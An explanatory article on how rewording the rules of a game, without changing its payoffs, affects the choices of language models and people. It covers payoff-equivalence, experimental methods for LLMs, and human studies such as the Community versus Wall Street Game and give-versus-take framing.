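# How rewording the rules of a game changes what language models choose

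## When two statements of the rules describe the same game

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations, called games, in which each participant's result depends on everyone's choices. The participants are called players, and a player's payoff is the number that the rules assign to an outcome for that player. The standard theory predicts choices from the available actions and the payoffs. It therefore predicts the same choices after a payoff-equivalent rewording, which changes the wording of the rules but not the actions or payoffs.

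People often depart from that prediction, and so do large language models. These are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they generate text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. A frame is the particular wording or story used to present a game to a player, and a framing effect is a difference in choices between two frames of the same game. "The same game" is the hard part to define. Researchers have applied the phrase to versions that differ by anything from a swap of two letters to a whole new sequence of moves, and a result about one kind of change may not hold for another.

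### A dilemma in two wordings

Here is a small game told as business:

> You run a firm and a stranger runs another. Each of you picks plan C or plan D without seeing the other's pick. If both firms pick C, each earns 5 points. If both pick D, each earns 3. If the picks differ, the firm with plan D earns 10 and the firm with plan C earns 2.

And here it is among friends:

> You and a friend each write C or D on a slip of paper and turn the slips over together. Two Cs earn each of you 5 points, and two Ds earn each of you 3. If the slips differ, whoever wrote D gets 10 points and whoever wrote C gets 2.

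Both texts reduce to one table, with your own payoff first in each cell.

| | Other chooses C | Other chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose C** | 5, 5 | 2, 10 |
| **You choose D** | 10, 2 | 3, 3 |

The numbers come from *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023), which tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2. If the other player chooses C, you get 10 from D and 5 from C. If the other player chooses D, you get 3 from D and 2 from C. D is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that does at least as well as any other whatever the other players do (here it does strictly better). The same holds for the other player, so both choose D and each get 3.

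That pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing alone. If you alone switched to C, your payoff would fall from 3 to 2. If both players chose C, each would get 5, but that is not an equilibrium, because either player could then switch to D and get 10. This game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which C is the cooperative action and D is defection. It is a social dilemma, a game in which pursuing one's own payoff can leave everyone worse off than cooperating. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, give the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator (10 here), R is the reward for joint cooperation (5), P is the punishment for joint defection (3), and S is the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone (2).

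The order of those four numbers determines which game it is. If the 10 becomes a 4, the text looks almost identical, but D is no longer dominant, because the best reply to C is now C. Lorè and Heydari classify that ordering as a different game, the Stag Hunt. Even a page of new story can leave the game unchanged, because it need not change the order of the numbers.

An experimenter takes the payoff table of the Prisoner's Dilemma as given, but someone who runs an auction or assigns pupils to schools can choose the rules. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' actions into an outcome, such as who gets an item and at what price. In a second-price auction, every bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is a dominant strategy. A mechanism is called strategy-proof when reporting your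 true values or preferences is a dominant strategy. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, test language models on strategy-proof mechanisms because the right answer is known without guessing what the opponents will do.

### How a language model plays

An experimenter writes the rules of the game into a prompt, the text that the model receives, and a small program reads the model's choice from its reply. Lorè and Heydari split the prompt into a system message and a user message. The system message set the scene and assigned the model a role, such as the head of a firm about to meet a counterpart. The user message listed the points for each of the four outcomes and asked for a single letter, C or D. Each run was a new conversation, so the model carried nothing over from earlier runs.

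The same prompt can produce C on one run and D on the next. To generate each word or word fragment, the model scores every candidate, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one candidate at random. Before converting the scores, the software divides them by a setting called temperature. Suppose a model at temperature 1 would answer C with probability 0.6 and D with probability 0.4, odds of 1.5 to 1. At temperature 0.5, the odds become 1.5 squared, or 2.25 to 1, and the model answers C about 69% of the time. At temperatures close to zero, it almost always answers C. A fair comparison of two wordings therefore uses the same temperature for both.

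A single answer is weak evidence for the same reason, so experimenters report choice rates. They send the prompt T times, count the runs in which the model chose a given action, and divide by T. For the cooperative action, this is the cooperation rate. Lorè and Heydari ran each combination of model, story and game 300 times at temperature 0.8. They chose that temperature partly because it matched the default in consumer chat applications, and partly because a low temperature can hide how variable the models are. With 300 runs and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, and two frames have to differ by about 8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 50 runs per frame, they have to differ by nearly 20 points.

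Doubling the number of runs does not always double the evidence. Zhu and colleagues aimed for about 50 repetitions per condition at temperature 0.5 and had the model write a short plan before each bid. In their sealed second-price auctions, about 40% of the plans were exact copies of another plan by the same model, in the same condition and with the same value for the item. Zhu and colleagues recomputed their main results without the copies. For part of its analysis, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) instead reports the probabilities that the model assigned to each next action, which avoids sampling noise.

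Researchers also need a rule for replies that the program cannot read. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) asked the model again up to twice, then recorded a defection if the reply was still unreadable. With this rule, a wording that only confused a model could look like one that made it less cooperative. To limit this error, they required that defections recorded this way make up no more than 2% of any collection run.

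A model that answers C to everything will look perfectly consistent across frames, so steady choice rates don't prove skill. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) note that a model can be invariant on their own benchmark because it ignores the game entirely. A test of skill also has to check whether the model's choices change when the payoffs do.

### What can change while the game stays the same

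**New names for the actions.** This is the strictest kind of rewording, and Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues give it an exact definition. Take a two-player game in which player 1 chooses an action a₁ from a set A₁, player 2 chooses a₂ from A₂, and uᵢ(a₁, a₂) is the payoff to player i. A frame f has its own names for the actions and its own payoffs uᵢᶠ. The frame is payoff-equivalent to the game if there are one-to-one relabelling maps ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, from the old names to the new ones, such that for every pair of actions and each player

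uᵢᶠ(ℓ₁(a₁), ℓ₂(a₂)) = uᵢ(a₁, a₂).

A researcher can check mechanically that two statements describe the same game by translating every new name back into the old one, rebuilding the payoff table and comparing it with the original cell by cell. If C becomes "blue" and D becomes "green", then blue against green must still give payoffs of 2 and 10. The program that reads the answers has to use the same translation. In the experiment of Han and colleagues, Option A is the defecting action and Option B the cooperative one, so anyone who assumed the usual order would count every defection as cooperation and every cooperation as defection.

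In games with several moves, the same idea applies to strategies, which are complete plans for what to do at each point. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) calls two sequential games strategically equivalent if each player's strategies in one game match those in the other one to one, and every matched combination gives each player the same payoff in both games. A solution of one game is then a solution of the other.

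The definition takes no account of connotation. "Share" and "betray" pass the check just as easily as "blue" and "green".

**New units for the payoffs.** Suppose every payoff u becomes u′ = λu + c, where λ is a positive constant and c is any constant. Points might become tenths of points, or everyone might get a bonus of 20. A player who is unsure what the other will do compares expected payoffs. Write U(a) for the payoff the player expects from action a, which is the average of u(a, b) over the other's possible actions b, weighted by how likely the player thinks each b is. Those weights add up to 1, so the rewritten game gives U′(a) = λU(a) + c. For any two actions a and a*,

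U′(a) − U′(a*) = λ[U(a) − U(a*)].

The constant c cancels, and a positive λ cannot change the sign of the difference. The best responses therefore stay the same under any belief about the other player, and so do the Nash equilibria. (A negative λ would reverse every preference, and a λ of zero would make the player indifferent among all outcomes.) One can check a rewording of this kind by looking for a single pair of λ and c that turns the whole old table into the new one.

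In *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, Tewolde (2021) shows that best responses stay the same even if the multiplier differs between players. The added constant may also depend on what the others choose, because a player cannot influence that part of the payoff. Tewolde also proves that, among transformations that act on each payoff separately, these are the only ones that preserve best responses in every possible game.

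The extra freedom is a problem when the subject is cooperation. If each player in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma gets 4 more points whenever the *other* one defects, D still beats C by 5 points against a cooperator and by 1 point against a defector, so every best response stays the same. But joint defection now pays 7 each and joint cooperation still pays 5, so there is no longer a dilemma. *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (2019) notes that there are several definitions of strategic equivalence, and that the right one depends on what one wants to preserve. For social dilemmas, the safe definition uses a single λ and a single c for the whole table.

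The same test shows that two studies can use different games under the same name. Han and colleagues state their Prisoner's Dilemma in penalties: 2 each if both players cooperate, 6 each if both defect, and if only one defects, 0 for the defector and 10 for the other. Defecting saves 2 points against a cooperator and 4 against a defector. In Lorè and Heydari's version, defecting gains 5 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. No positive multiplier turns 5 and 1 into 2 and 4, so these are different games, and a difference in results between the two experiments is not a framing effect.

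Han and colleagues multiplied their penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. They note that behaviour should stay constant only if the player cares about nothing but the stated penalties and the penalties' numerical form does not itself influence the choice. Their story of a criminal interrogation stayed the same at every scale. Payoffs in money add another complication, because a thousand times as many dollars need not be worth a thousand times as much to anyone.

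**Statements that the rules already imply.** A designer can add a sentence that follows from the rules. Zhu and colleagues did this for the second-price auction with a text that includes the line "Your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay." This is true because the winner pays the highest of the *other* bids. Adding the sentence does not change the payoffs, and a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from it.

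A new sentence leaves the game unchanged if you can derive it from the original rules without outside facts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "Whatever the other player does, D earns you more" passes this test. "Most players choose D" fails even if it is true, because it adds information about the other players. "You should choose D" is a borderline case. It follows from the rules if the player wants only points, but it also reveals the prompt author's recommendation, which a model could follow without understanding the game.

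**The story can change while the payoffs stay the same.** Most of what people call framing is of this kind. Lorè and Heydari presented their payoff tables with five different stories, including a diplomatic summit, a business meeting and a chat between friends. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes one payoff structure with the standard labels "Cooperate" and "Defect", in moral terms of cooperation and exploitation, or in terms of risk and vulnerability. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* changes a game's setting to a chief executive's office but keeps the payoffs and past moves the same.

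A story contains sentences that the payoff table leaves out, so comparing tables is not enough to show that two prompts describe the same game. Someone also has to compare the texts line by line and check whether the goal, the number of encounters or the description of the other player has changed. In Lorè and Heydari's prompts, the stated goal and the description of the other player both change. In the business story, the player aims for the largest profit for the firm, and the rival executive also wants profit. In the friendship story, the player aims for whatever most benefits the friendship and fits the player's own values, "measured by a subjective score in points", and the friend also wants to preserve the friendship. In both cases the message with the payoffs includes an instruction to get the highest score, so one can argue that the task is the same. But a model that cooperates more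 with the friend may be doing so because the prompt gave it a different goal. A strict test would have used the same goal sentence in both stories.

Translation can go wrong in the same place. Han and colleagues took their Arabic and Chinese prompts from an earlier project. Both list penalties, as the English prompt does, but then set the goal of maximising a reward. The researchers kept this wording and treated the study's five languages as five different stimuli.

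The number of encounters matters just as much. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, works through a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 3 each for joint cooperation and 2 each for joint defection. When only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Suppose that after every round there is a 60% chance of another. A player who cooperates until the other defects, and defects from then on, expects 7.5 points in total against a player with the same plan. Constant defection against that plan brings only 7, so defection is no longer dominant. Lorè and Heydari ruled this out by stating in each story that the meeting happens once. Without that sentence, the player would have to guess whether there would be more meetings.

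**A new order of moves.** The game is essentially the same if the two friends write their slips one after the other and the second writer does not see the first slip. It becomes a different game if the second writer can see it, because that player then has four plans instead of two: always C, always D, copy the first slip, or do the opposite. Two players who care only about their own points still end with 3 each, since D is the better reply to either slip, but the change matters to a second player who likes to return favours.

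Theorists sort such cases with the reduced normal form, a single table of each player's complete plans in which plans that always lead to the same consequences are merged. *Compactification of Extensive Game Structures and Backward Dominance Procedure* (2019) describes the usual convention that two sequential games are equivalent if and only if their tables match up to relabelling. *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures* (2019) restates a 1952 result by F. B. Thompson that two finite games share a reduced normal form exactly when finitely many steps, each using one of four elementary operations, turn one game into the other. These operations include swapping the order of two moves made without knowledge of each other, merging a player's successive decisions into one, and adding a move that has no effect.

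Treating two games as the same because they share a reduced normal form is too loose for some purposes, since several established ways of solving a game can give different answers for the two. The most important practical example is replacing a sealed-bid auction with a rising-price auction that keeps the same winner and payment. Strictly speaking, this is a new game with the same final allocation. If bidders do better in it, that may be because of the new sequence of decisions rather than the wording.

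### When a player should ignore the wording

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in 1986 that any theory of rational choice has to include description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead to the same decision. The principle applies to games only if the player cares about nothing but the stated payoffs and the wording carries no information about the other players. If either condition fails, it can be sensible to choose differently when the wording changes.

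Capraro and colleagues explain how the payoff condition can fail. A player with outcome-based preferences ranks outcomes by who gets how much. Such a player can be generous or envious, but rewording the rules doesn't change the ranking. A player with language-based preferences also cares how the rules describe an action, and may refuse to "cheat" while having no objection to "option B". For this player the two frames are different games, even though the printed payoffs are the same. Whether one calls this irrational depends on whether one thinks the player is entitled to care about wording, and someone hired to maximise points may not be.

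Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects*, discuss how wording conveys information. Speakers choose their words for reasons, and listeners can infer those reasons. For example, people are more likely to describe a research team by its success rate if they think well of the team. A listener who hears the success rate rather than the failure rate can therefore infer that the speaker probably thinks well of the team, even though the two rates are logically equivalent. Similarly, a player who reads that a game is between friends may reasonably infer that the person who set it up expects friendly play, and that the other player has read the same words.

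Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, adds a third excuse, ignorance. A student who has read different speeches under the names Cicero and Tully, and does not know that they were the same man, may rate them differently without being incoherent. The excuse applies only if the person thinks the two descriptions might pick out different things and the supposed difference is relevant to the judgement. It does not cover a shopper who finds that a dress fits better on hearing that it is by Givenchy.

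Tversky and Kahneman set a stricter standard. They held that people should make the same choice under two descriptions if they would agree on reflection that both state the same problem. Fisher replies that judging two descriptions side by side is a different task from judging one alone, and that people may read the same words differently in the two settings. Experiments with language models nearly always show one frame at a time. Still, not having seen the other version is a weak excuse when the prompt gives all four payoffs, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, because a player can work out the dominant strategy from one version alone.

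### How a frame can rightly change a choice

The Stag Hunt shows how information about the other player can affect a player's choice. The story comes from Rousseau, and Skyrms assigns numbers to the outcomes. Two hunters each decide whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Each gets 4 if they hunt the stag together, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. A hunter who chooses a hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Both hunting the stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares, because in each case a hunter who switches alone does worse.

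Let p be your estimate of the probability that the other hunter goes for the stag. Hunting the stag then has an expected payoff of 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p, while the hare gives a certain 3, so the stag is the better choice only if p is above 3/4. A player who thinks the other hunter is equally likely to choose either animal expects 2 from the stag and takes the hare.

Skyrms notes that Hume's example of two men rowing a boat has the same structure as the stag hunt. Suppose the hunters' version, with each man alone in the forest, leaves you 70% confident that the other will cooperate. Hunting the stag is then worth 2.8 on average, so you should take the hare. Suppose the rowers' version, with both of you on one bench, raises your confidence to 80%. Rowing is then worth 3.2 on average, so you should row. The payoffs are the same in both versions, and both choices are correct, provided the story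 really is a guide to what the other player will do.

The rule for rescaling payoffs is so narrow because preserving their order is not enough when a player is unsure what the other will do. In the same example, squaring every payoff keeps the order (16, 9, 0) but lowers the threshold for hunting stag to p > 9/16, so a player who is 70% confident that the other will hunt stag should switch to it.

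This kind of defence fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Let q be the probability that the other player cooperates. The advantage of D over C is 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q, which is at least 1 for any q from 0 to 1. However a frame changes q, D remains the better choice for a player who cares only about its own payoff.

The last clause matters. If two friends value having cooperated with each other at an extra 6 points, joint cooperation is worth 11 to each, more than the 10 from defecting on a cooperator, and C becomes the better choice once q is above 1/2. Their Prisoner's Dilemma has become a Stag Hunt, where the best choice depends on trust. A player who instead adds up both players' points should cooperate if q is below 3/4, because with these numbers a mismatch yields 12 points in total and joint cooperation only 10. If a friendlier story raised q from 0.7 to 0.8, this player would have a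 reason to defect.

A shift in cooperation between two frames of the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore needs an explanation other than a change in the model's beliefs about the other player. The model may have adopted another goal, possibly from the prompt, or it may have misread the rules or responded to the words without working through the payoffs. A shift in the Stag Hunt is harder to interpret, because the model could reasonably trust the other player more under one frame than the other. In strategy-proof mechanisms, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a change in beliefs about the other players doesn't justify a change in choice. For example, a bidder in a second-price auction who wants only its own profit has no reason to change its bid when a new description changes its opinion of its rivals.

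## How people play the same game under different names and descriptions

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group 72% chose A. A second group read that 400 people would die under programme C, while programme D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D, but support for the safe programme fell from 72% to 22% when the outcomes were described as deaths instead of lives saved.

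Nobody else acts in that problem, so the wording can only affect how a person weighs the outcomes. In a game, it can also affect what a player expects the others to do. Much of the later work on games tries to separate these two effects. Some of the framing effects in this work are large and more are small, and in a fair number of experiments the wording made no detectable difference.

### One game under two names

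Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The name of the game*, had Stanford undergraduates play seven rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same partner. The rules were identical for everyone, but the game was called the "Community Game" for half the students and the "Wall Street Game" for the other half. A second experiment, in Hebrew, did the same with Israeli pilots. In both experiments, first-round cooperation was roughly 30 to 40 percentage points higher under the community name. Cooperation then fell under both names, as players answered defection with defection, but it stayed higher in the Community Game.

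Residential assistants at Stanford and flight instructors in Israel tried to predict the first moves of players they knew, but their predictions failed to separate the cooperators from the defectors. They also underestimated the effect of the game's name. Even when told about the change of name, they moved their forecasts by only about 15 to 20 points.

This is the most famous result in the field, but it comes from only 48 players. Bernold and colleagues list the difference as 34.6 percentage points in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023). With 24 players under each name and one choice per player, the margin of error is about 28 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from 6 to 63 points.

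Later experiments used other names, and some used a different game, the public goods game. Each member of a group receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally. In Bernold and colleagues' version, four players had 20 points each and the experimenter multiplied the pot by 1.6. Each point contributed therefore returns 0.4 points to every player, including the contributor. Contributing nothing is a dominant strategy, but each player ends with 32 points if everyone contributes everything and only 20 if nobody contributes. The game is a social dilemma like the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it has more players and lets them choose how much to cooperate.

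Bernold and colleagues collected eleven comparisons of names in the two games. Six test a friendly name against a less friendly one and have a reported difference. Besides Liberman's, these include experiments by Ellingsen and colleagues (2012), by De Haan and Van Veldhuizen (2015), by Brandts and Schwieren (2009), and by Columbus, Münich and Gerpott, in *Playing a different game*. Eriksson and Strimling ran the largest experiment, described in *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*.

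| Experiment | Game | People | Names compared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberman and colleagues | Prisoner's Dilemma, 7 rounds | 48 | Community, Wall Street | +34.6 |
| Ellingsen and colleagues | Prisoner's Dilemma | 448 | Community, Stock Market | +18.5 |
| Columbus and colleagues | Prisoner's Dilemma | 204 | Community, Stock Exchange | +10.7 |
| De Haan and Van Veldhuizen | Prisoner's Dilemma | 52 | Community, Banker | −8.9 |
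| Eriksson and Strimling | Public goods | 528 | Teamwork, Paying Taxes | +8.7 |
| Brandts and Schwieren | Public goods | 93 | Community, Stock Exchange | −0.5 |

A positive number means more cooperation under the friendlier name. The numbers are percentage points of the cooperation rate for the Prisoner's Dilemma and percentages of the available money for public goods games. Chance could account for most of the disagreement among the four Prisoner's Dilemma results. De Haan and Van Veldhuizen's result of −8.9, from 52 players, has a margin of error of about 27 points, so a true effect of +15 is compatible with it and with the other three results. The public goods results are smaller, and the 8.7 points in Eriksson and Strimling's experiment narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

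The remaining experiments in the collection mostly compared one loaded name with a neutral description, and none found a significant difference. Names may still matter, because people may respond to a neutral description much as they would to a friendly or hostile one. Engel and Rand (2014) found more cooperation under a cooperative description of the Prisoner's Dilemma than under a competitive one, and people who read a neutral description behaved like those who read the cooperative one. An experimenter who had tested only the cooperative and neutral versions would have reported no framing effect.

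Players also bring their own associations to a neutrally described game, and Eriksson and Strimling concluded that these can matter about as much as a label does. One player might read "you may transfer points to a common account" and think of a team, while another thinks of a tax return. When experimenters remove a game's name, players still frame the game, but the experimenters no longer control how.

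Bernold and colleagues tested the effect of a game's title on 188 people in Zurich, who played the same game as the "Community Game", "Wall Street Game", "Environment Game" or simply "Game". The title appeared on the instructions and in every subheading, and each participant had to type it into the computer before starting. It made no difference to what people contributed in a single round, or to how much they said they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. When the same participants played ten rounds with changing partners, however, those in the Community Game contributed more than those in the Wall Street Game, whose contributions dropped steeply.

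### Giving and taking

Experimenters can also keep a game's name and describe the players' choice differently. In 1995 James Andreoni told some players of a public goods game that money they put into the pot would benefit the others, and told the rest that money they kept out of it would cost the others. The payoffs were the same, but players contributed about twice as much under the first wording. Contributions in other repeated public goods games have usually differed in the same direction. Wording may affect reactions to free riders less than it affects contributions. Cubitt, Drouvelis and Gächter (2011) found that, for a given pattern of contributions, neither players' emotions nor their punishments depended on whether the instructions described the choice as giving or taking.

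Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2019), in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, ran the cleanest version of this comparison. Two players each start with 100 Talers, the currency of the experiment. In the give version, each decides how many Talers g to send to the other, and the experimenter doubles whatever arrives. Player i then earns

πᵢ = 100 − gᵢ + 2gⱼ.

In the take version, each decides how many Talers t to move from the other's account to their own, and the experimenter doubles whatever is left behind. Player i then earns

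πᵢ = 2(100 − tⱼ) + tᵢ.

Replacing every t with 100 − g turns the second formula into the first, so taking 70 is the same act as giving 30. This is a relabelling in the strict sense. A player who wants only money gives nothing in the first version and takes everything in the second. If both players do this, each ends with 100 Talers, though each could have had 200.

The instructions avoided the words "give" and "take" and described only who could transfer what to whom. Of the 106 players, 52 saw the give version and 54 the take version. Cooperation was more than twice as high in the give version. The estimated difference was 36 points, with a standard error of just under 10, in a regression suited to answers that pile up at the ends of a scale. This estimate refers to an underlying scale without limits at 0 and 100, so it overstates the difference in the Talers people transferred, but the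 effect is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Goerg and colleagues then removed the other player's choice by using a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money and the other receives what is left. They gave 200 Talers either to the dictator, who could send some to the receiver, or to the receiver, from whom the dictator could take some. In both cases, they doubled the receiver's share. Among 96 dictators, the wording made no significant difference to generosity. The estimated effect was 3.6 points with a standard error of 9, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible, but one as large as in the Prisoner's Dilemma is unlikely.

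Dreber and colleagues (2013) ran three large experiments and found that giving the dictator game a social label did not change how much dictators gave. Dictators don't have to predict anyone else's choice, so if the label had changed how much they cared about others, it should have changed their gifts.

### Expectations about the other player

If a frame works by changing what players expect of each other, it shouldn't affect a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma between people who care only about points, but many people care about other things too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 5, 3 and 2, the two friends who valued joint cooperation at an extra 6 points, or 11 in all, were playing a Stag Hunt. Each does better to cooperate only if the other is more likely than not to cooperate, so a name that both have read can determine their choices by changing what each expects of the other.

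This mechanism can turn a small difference in expectations into a large difference in behavior. Someone who puts the chance of cooperation at 45% under one name and 55% under another will defect in the first case and cooperate in the second. Anyone who expects others to react this way has a further reason to do the same. That might explain why the people Liberman and colleagues asked to predict players' moves expected an effect in the right direction but only about half as large as the actual effect.

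Ellingsen and colleagues devised a test in which the players move one after the other, and the second sees what the first did. If tastes are the same as before, a second mover who sees C cooperates, because that yields 11 rather than 10, and one who sees D defects, because that yields 3 rather than 2. A first mover who foresees this expects 11 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, and so cooperates. Neither player has to guess what the other will do, so the name should make no difference. If the name changed people's tastes instead, it should still affect their choices. For instance, if the extra 6 points applied only under the friendly name, second movers would answer C with C in the Community Game and with D in the Stock Market Game.

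When Ellingsen and colleagues had both players choose at the same time, the community name raised cooperation. The effect disappeared when the players moved in turn, and also when only one player controlled their own action, so that the name could not indicate what the other intended. Both results fit the view that frames help people coordinate, but not the view that the word "community" makes people want to cooperate.

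Even without a story, the way a game's description links the players' actions can change what they expect each other to do. *How Framing Influences Strategic Interactions* (Hsee, Imas and Li, 2025) compared two ways of stating payoffs. One gives the result of every combination of actions, as a payoff table does. The other states what happens if the players choose the same action and what happens if they choose different ones. The second wording made people more confident that their partner would also cooperate, and it raised cooperation in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt.

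That response can be sound in the Stag Hunt, because the stag is worth hunting if the other hunter is likely to join in. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it looks more like a mistake for a player who wants only points. Suppose such a player assumes the other will match either choice with probability m. With the payoffs above, C seems to earn an average of 5m + 2(1 − m) points and D an average of 3m + 10(1 − m), so C looks better once m exceeds 0.8. But two strangers choosing at the same time cannot affect each other's choice. Talk of "the same action" may encourage people to reason as though they could.

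Masiliūnas and Nax (2020), in *Framing and Repeated Competition*, also compared abstract wording with economic wording in several competitive games. In a game of strategic complements, a player who expects tougher competition wants to compete harder. In a game of strategic substitutes, the same expectation makes the player want to compete less. A frame that made people more competitive should raise competition in both. The economic wording raised it in the game of complements and in a contest for a prize, but not in the game of substitutes. Masiliūnas and Nax conclude that the frame worked mainly by changing what players expected of others, and that its effect faded as players saw what the others did.

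The effect of a game's name doesn't always fade with repetition. In the ten-round game in Zurich, the difference between names appeared only with repetition. If names work by changing what players expect of each other, both outcomes are possible. Experience can correct a false expectation, but players who start out expecting cooperation may also cooperate enough to confirm it. Which happens probably depends on how people respond to each other's first moves.

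*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports a reversal of the usual effect in a repeated dilemma with sequential moves. People contributed *more* in the Wall Street Game than in the Community Game. The difference vanished once the analysis accounted for what players expected from others and what they thought others expected from them. So a name's effect on cooperation can vary, and sequential moves do not always remove it. Its persistence is less surprising in a repeated game, because even a second mover has to guess what will happen in the next round.

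Much of the evidence on beliefs has a weakness. Goerg and colleagues found that people who cooperated more also expected more cooperation, and that both cooperation and expected cooperation were higher in the give version. But they asked about expectations after the players had chosen. Someone who has just taken 80 Talers from a stranger has a motive to think that the stranger would do the same. A small payment for correct guesses reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The sequential test is more convincing because it doesn't rely on people's reports of their expectations.

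### When the words themselves matter to the player

Capraro and colleagues define an outcome-based preference as one that can be written as a function v(π₁, …, πₙ) of the payoffs to all n players. Relabelling a game leaves every payoff unchanged, so if people's choices change with the wording and their beliefs about others do not, no such function can explain the change. Capraro and colleagues add that a different decision rule doesn't help, because a player who minimises regret or guards against the worst case still evaluates the same outcomes. Limited reasoning ability is also a poor explanation in a dictator game, where anyone can see which choice brings the most money.

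They therefore consider games in which utility depends explicitly on the language that describes the actions. The following numbers are only an illustration of how this works. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, D is better than C by 1 + 4q points, where q is the probability that the other cooperates. If the rules call D "cheating" and the player dislikes cheating as much as losing k points, the advantage becomes

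1 + 4q − k.

With k above 5, the player cooperates whatever the other does. With k = 3, the player cooperates only if q is below 1/2, because defecting against a defector gains so little. Greater trust would make this player less cooperative, the opposite of its effect on the two players who value joint cooperation.

The language account also predicts that wording should matter when players have nothing to guess about anyone else. In dictator games, the title and the direction of the transfer mostly don't have this effect. There is better evidence for the words used for the actions themselves. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of money and the other can turn it down, which leaves both with nothing. The responder's choice doesn't depend on any belief about what the proposer will do, because the offer has already been made. Eriksson and colleagues (2017) found that responders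 turned down offers more often when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff".

In Capraro and Vanzo (2019), dictators decided whether 50 cents went to themselves or to the recipient. People were more generous when the selfish option was worded as stealing or taking than when the choice was worded as giving or donating. In the trade-off game, one person chooses between an equal division among three people and an unequal one with a larger total. People were more likely to choose the equal division when it was called "more fair", and the unequal one when it was called "more generous". Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021) found that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on whether the actions were labelled "I cooperate" and "I cheat" or A and B, although in that game beliefs about what the other player would do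 could also have played a part.

People who seem to dislike a word may be respecting a norm that the word brings to mind. In *Rhetoric matters*, Chang, Chen and Krupka (2019) changed the description of a series of dictator games and concluded that the wording evoked norms, which then influenced the choices. Columbus and colleagues similarly propose that the name "stock exchange" makes people cooperate less because they see a sharper conflict of interests. On both views, people respond to the kind of situation they think they are in as well as to the payoffs.

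Researchers can accidentally change how people play through the wording of their instructions. *Mine, Ours or Yours?* compares three sets of instructions that experimenters had already been using for a classroom dictator game. People gave the receiver an average of 52% when the instructions made the task seem like dividing a common sum, and 35% when they made it seem like an act of generosity.

The evidence suggests that a title such as "Community Game" works mainly by changing what players expect others to do, and that a morally loaded name for an action can change what players want to do. The two effects aren't clearly separate. Some experimenters have found that dictators are more generous when the money starts with the receiver, while others, including Goerg and colleagues, have not.

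### What a choice of words gives away

Sher and McKenzie proposed in 2006 that listeners learn something from a speaker's choice of words. People tend to call a glass "half empty" if it was previously full and "half full" if it was previously empty, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably infer that someone has drunk from it.

Players might infer from the name "Community Game" that most people treat the game as a joint venture, or that cooperation is the proper thing to do. The first inference changes a player's expectations, so the information and belief accounts predict the same behaviour in many experiments. The accounts can predict different behaviour when the name is chosen at random. Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin in front of everyone to choose the name, then announces it. The toss reveals nothing about the experimenter's opinion or how people usually play, so the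 name's effect should shrink or vanish if the information account is right. The effect could survive under the coordination account, because everyone has still heard the same name and knows that the others have heard it too.

The dictator games partly limit the information account. If people took a friendly name as a sign of what the experimenter considered proper, dictators should have acted on it, but in Dreber and colleagues' experiments they didn't. People may therefore learn more from a title about the other players than about right conduct. Instructions that imply who owns the money are different, because a person who has to divide it has good reason to want to know whose it is.

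Framing effects look more reasonable under this account than under the other two. A conditional cooperator who takes a friendly title as a sign that others will play friendly is using evidence, and may be right. But that doesn't justify a framing effect in a player of the Prisoner's Dilemma who wants only points.

### The size of the human effect

Across the four Prisoner's Dilemma experiments in the table, cooperation was on average about 14 percentage points higher under a friendly name than under a competitive one if each experiment counts equally, and about 16 points higher if each person does. At that average, a cooperation rate of 50% under the competitive name would become about 65% under the friendly one. The differences range from −9 to +35 points, and the two most extreme come from the two smallest samples. In public goods games, the two comparisons between friendly and competitive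 names found differences of about 9 points and zero.

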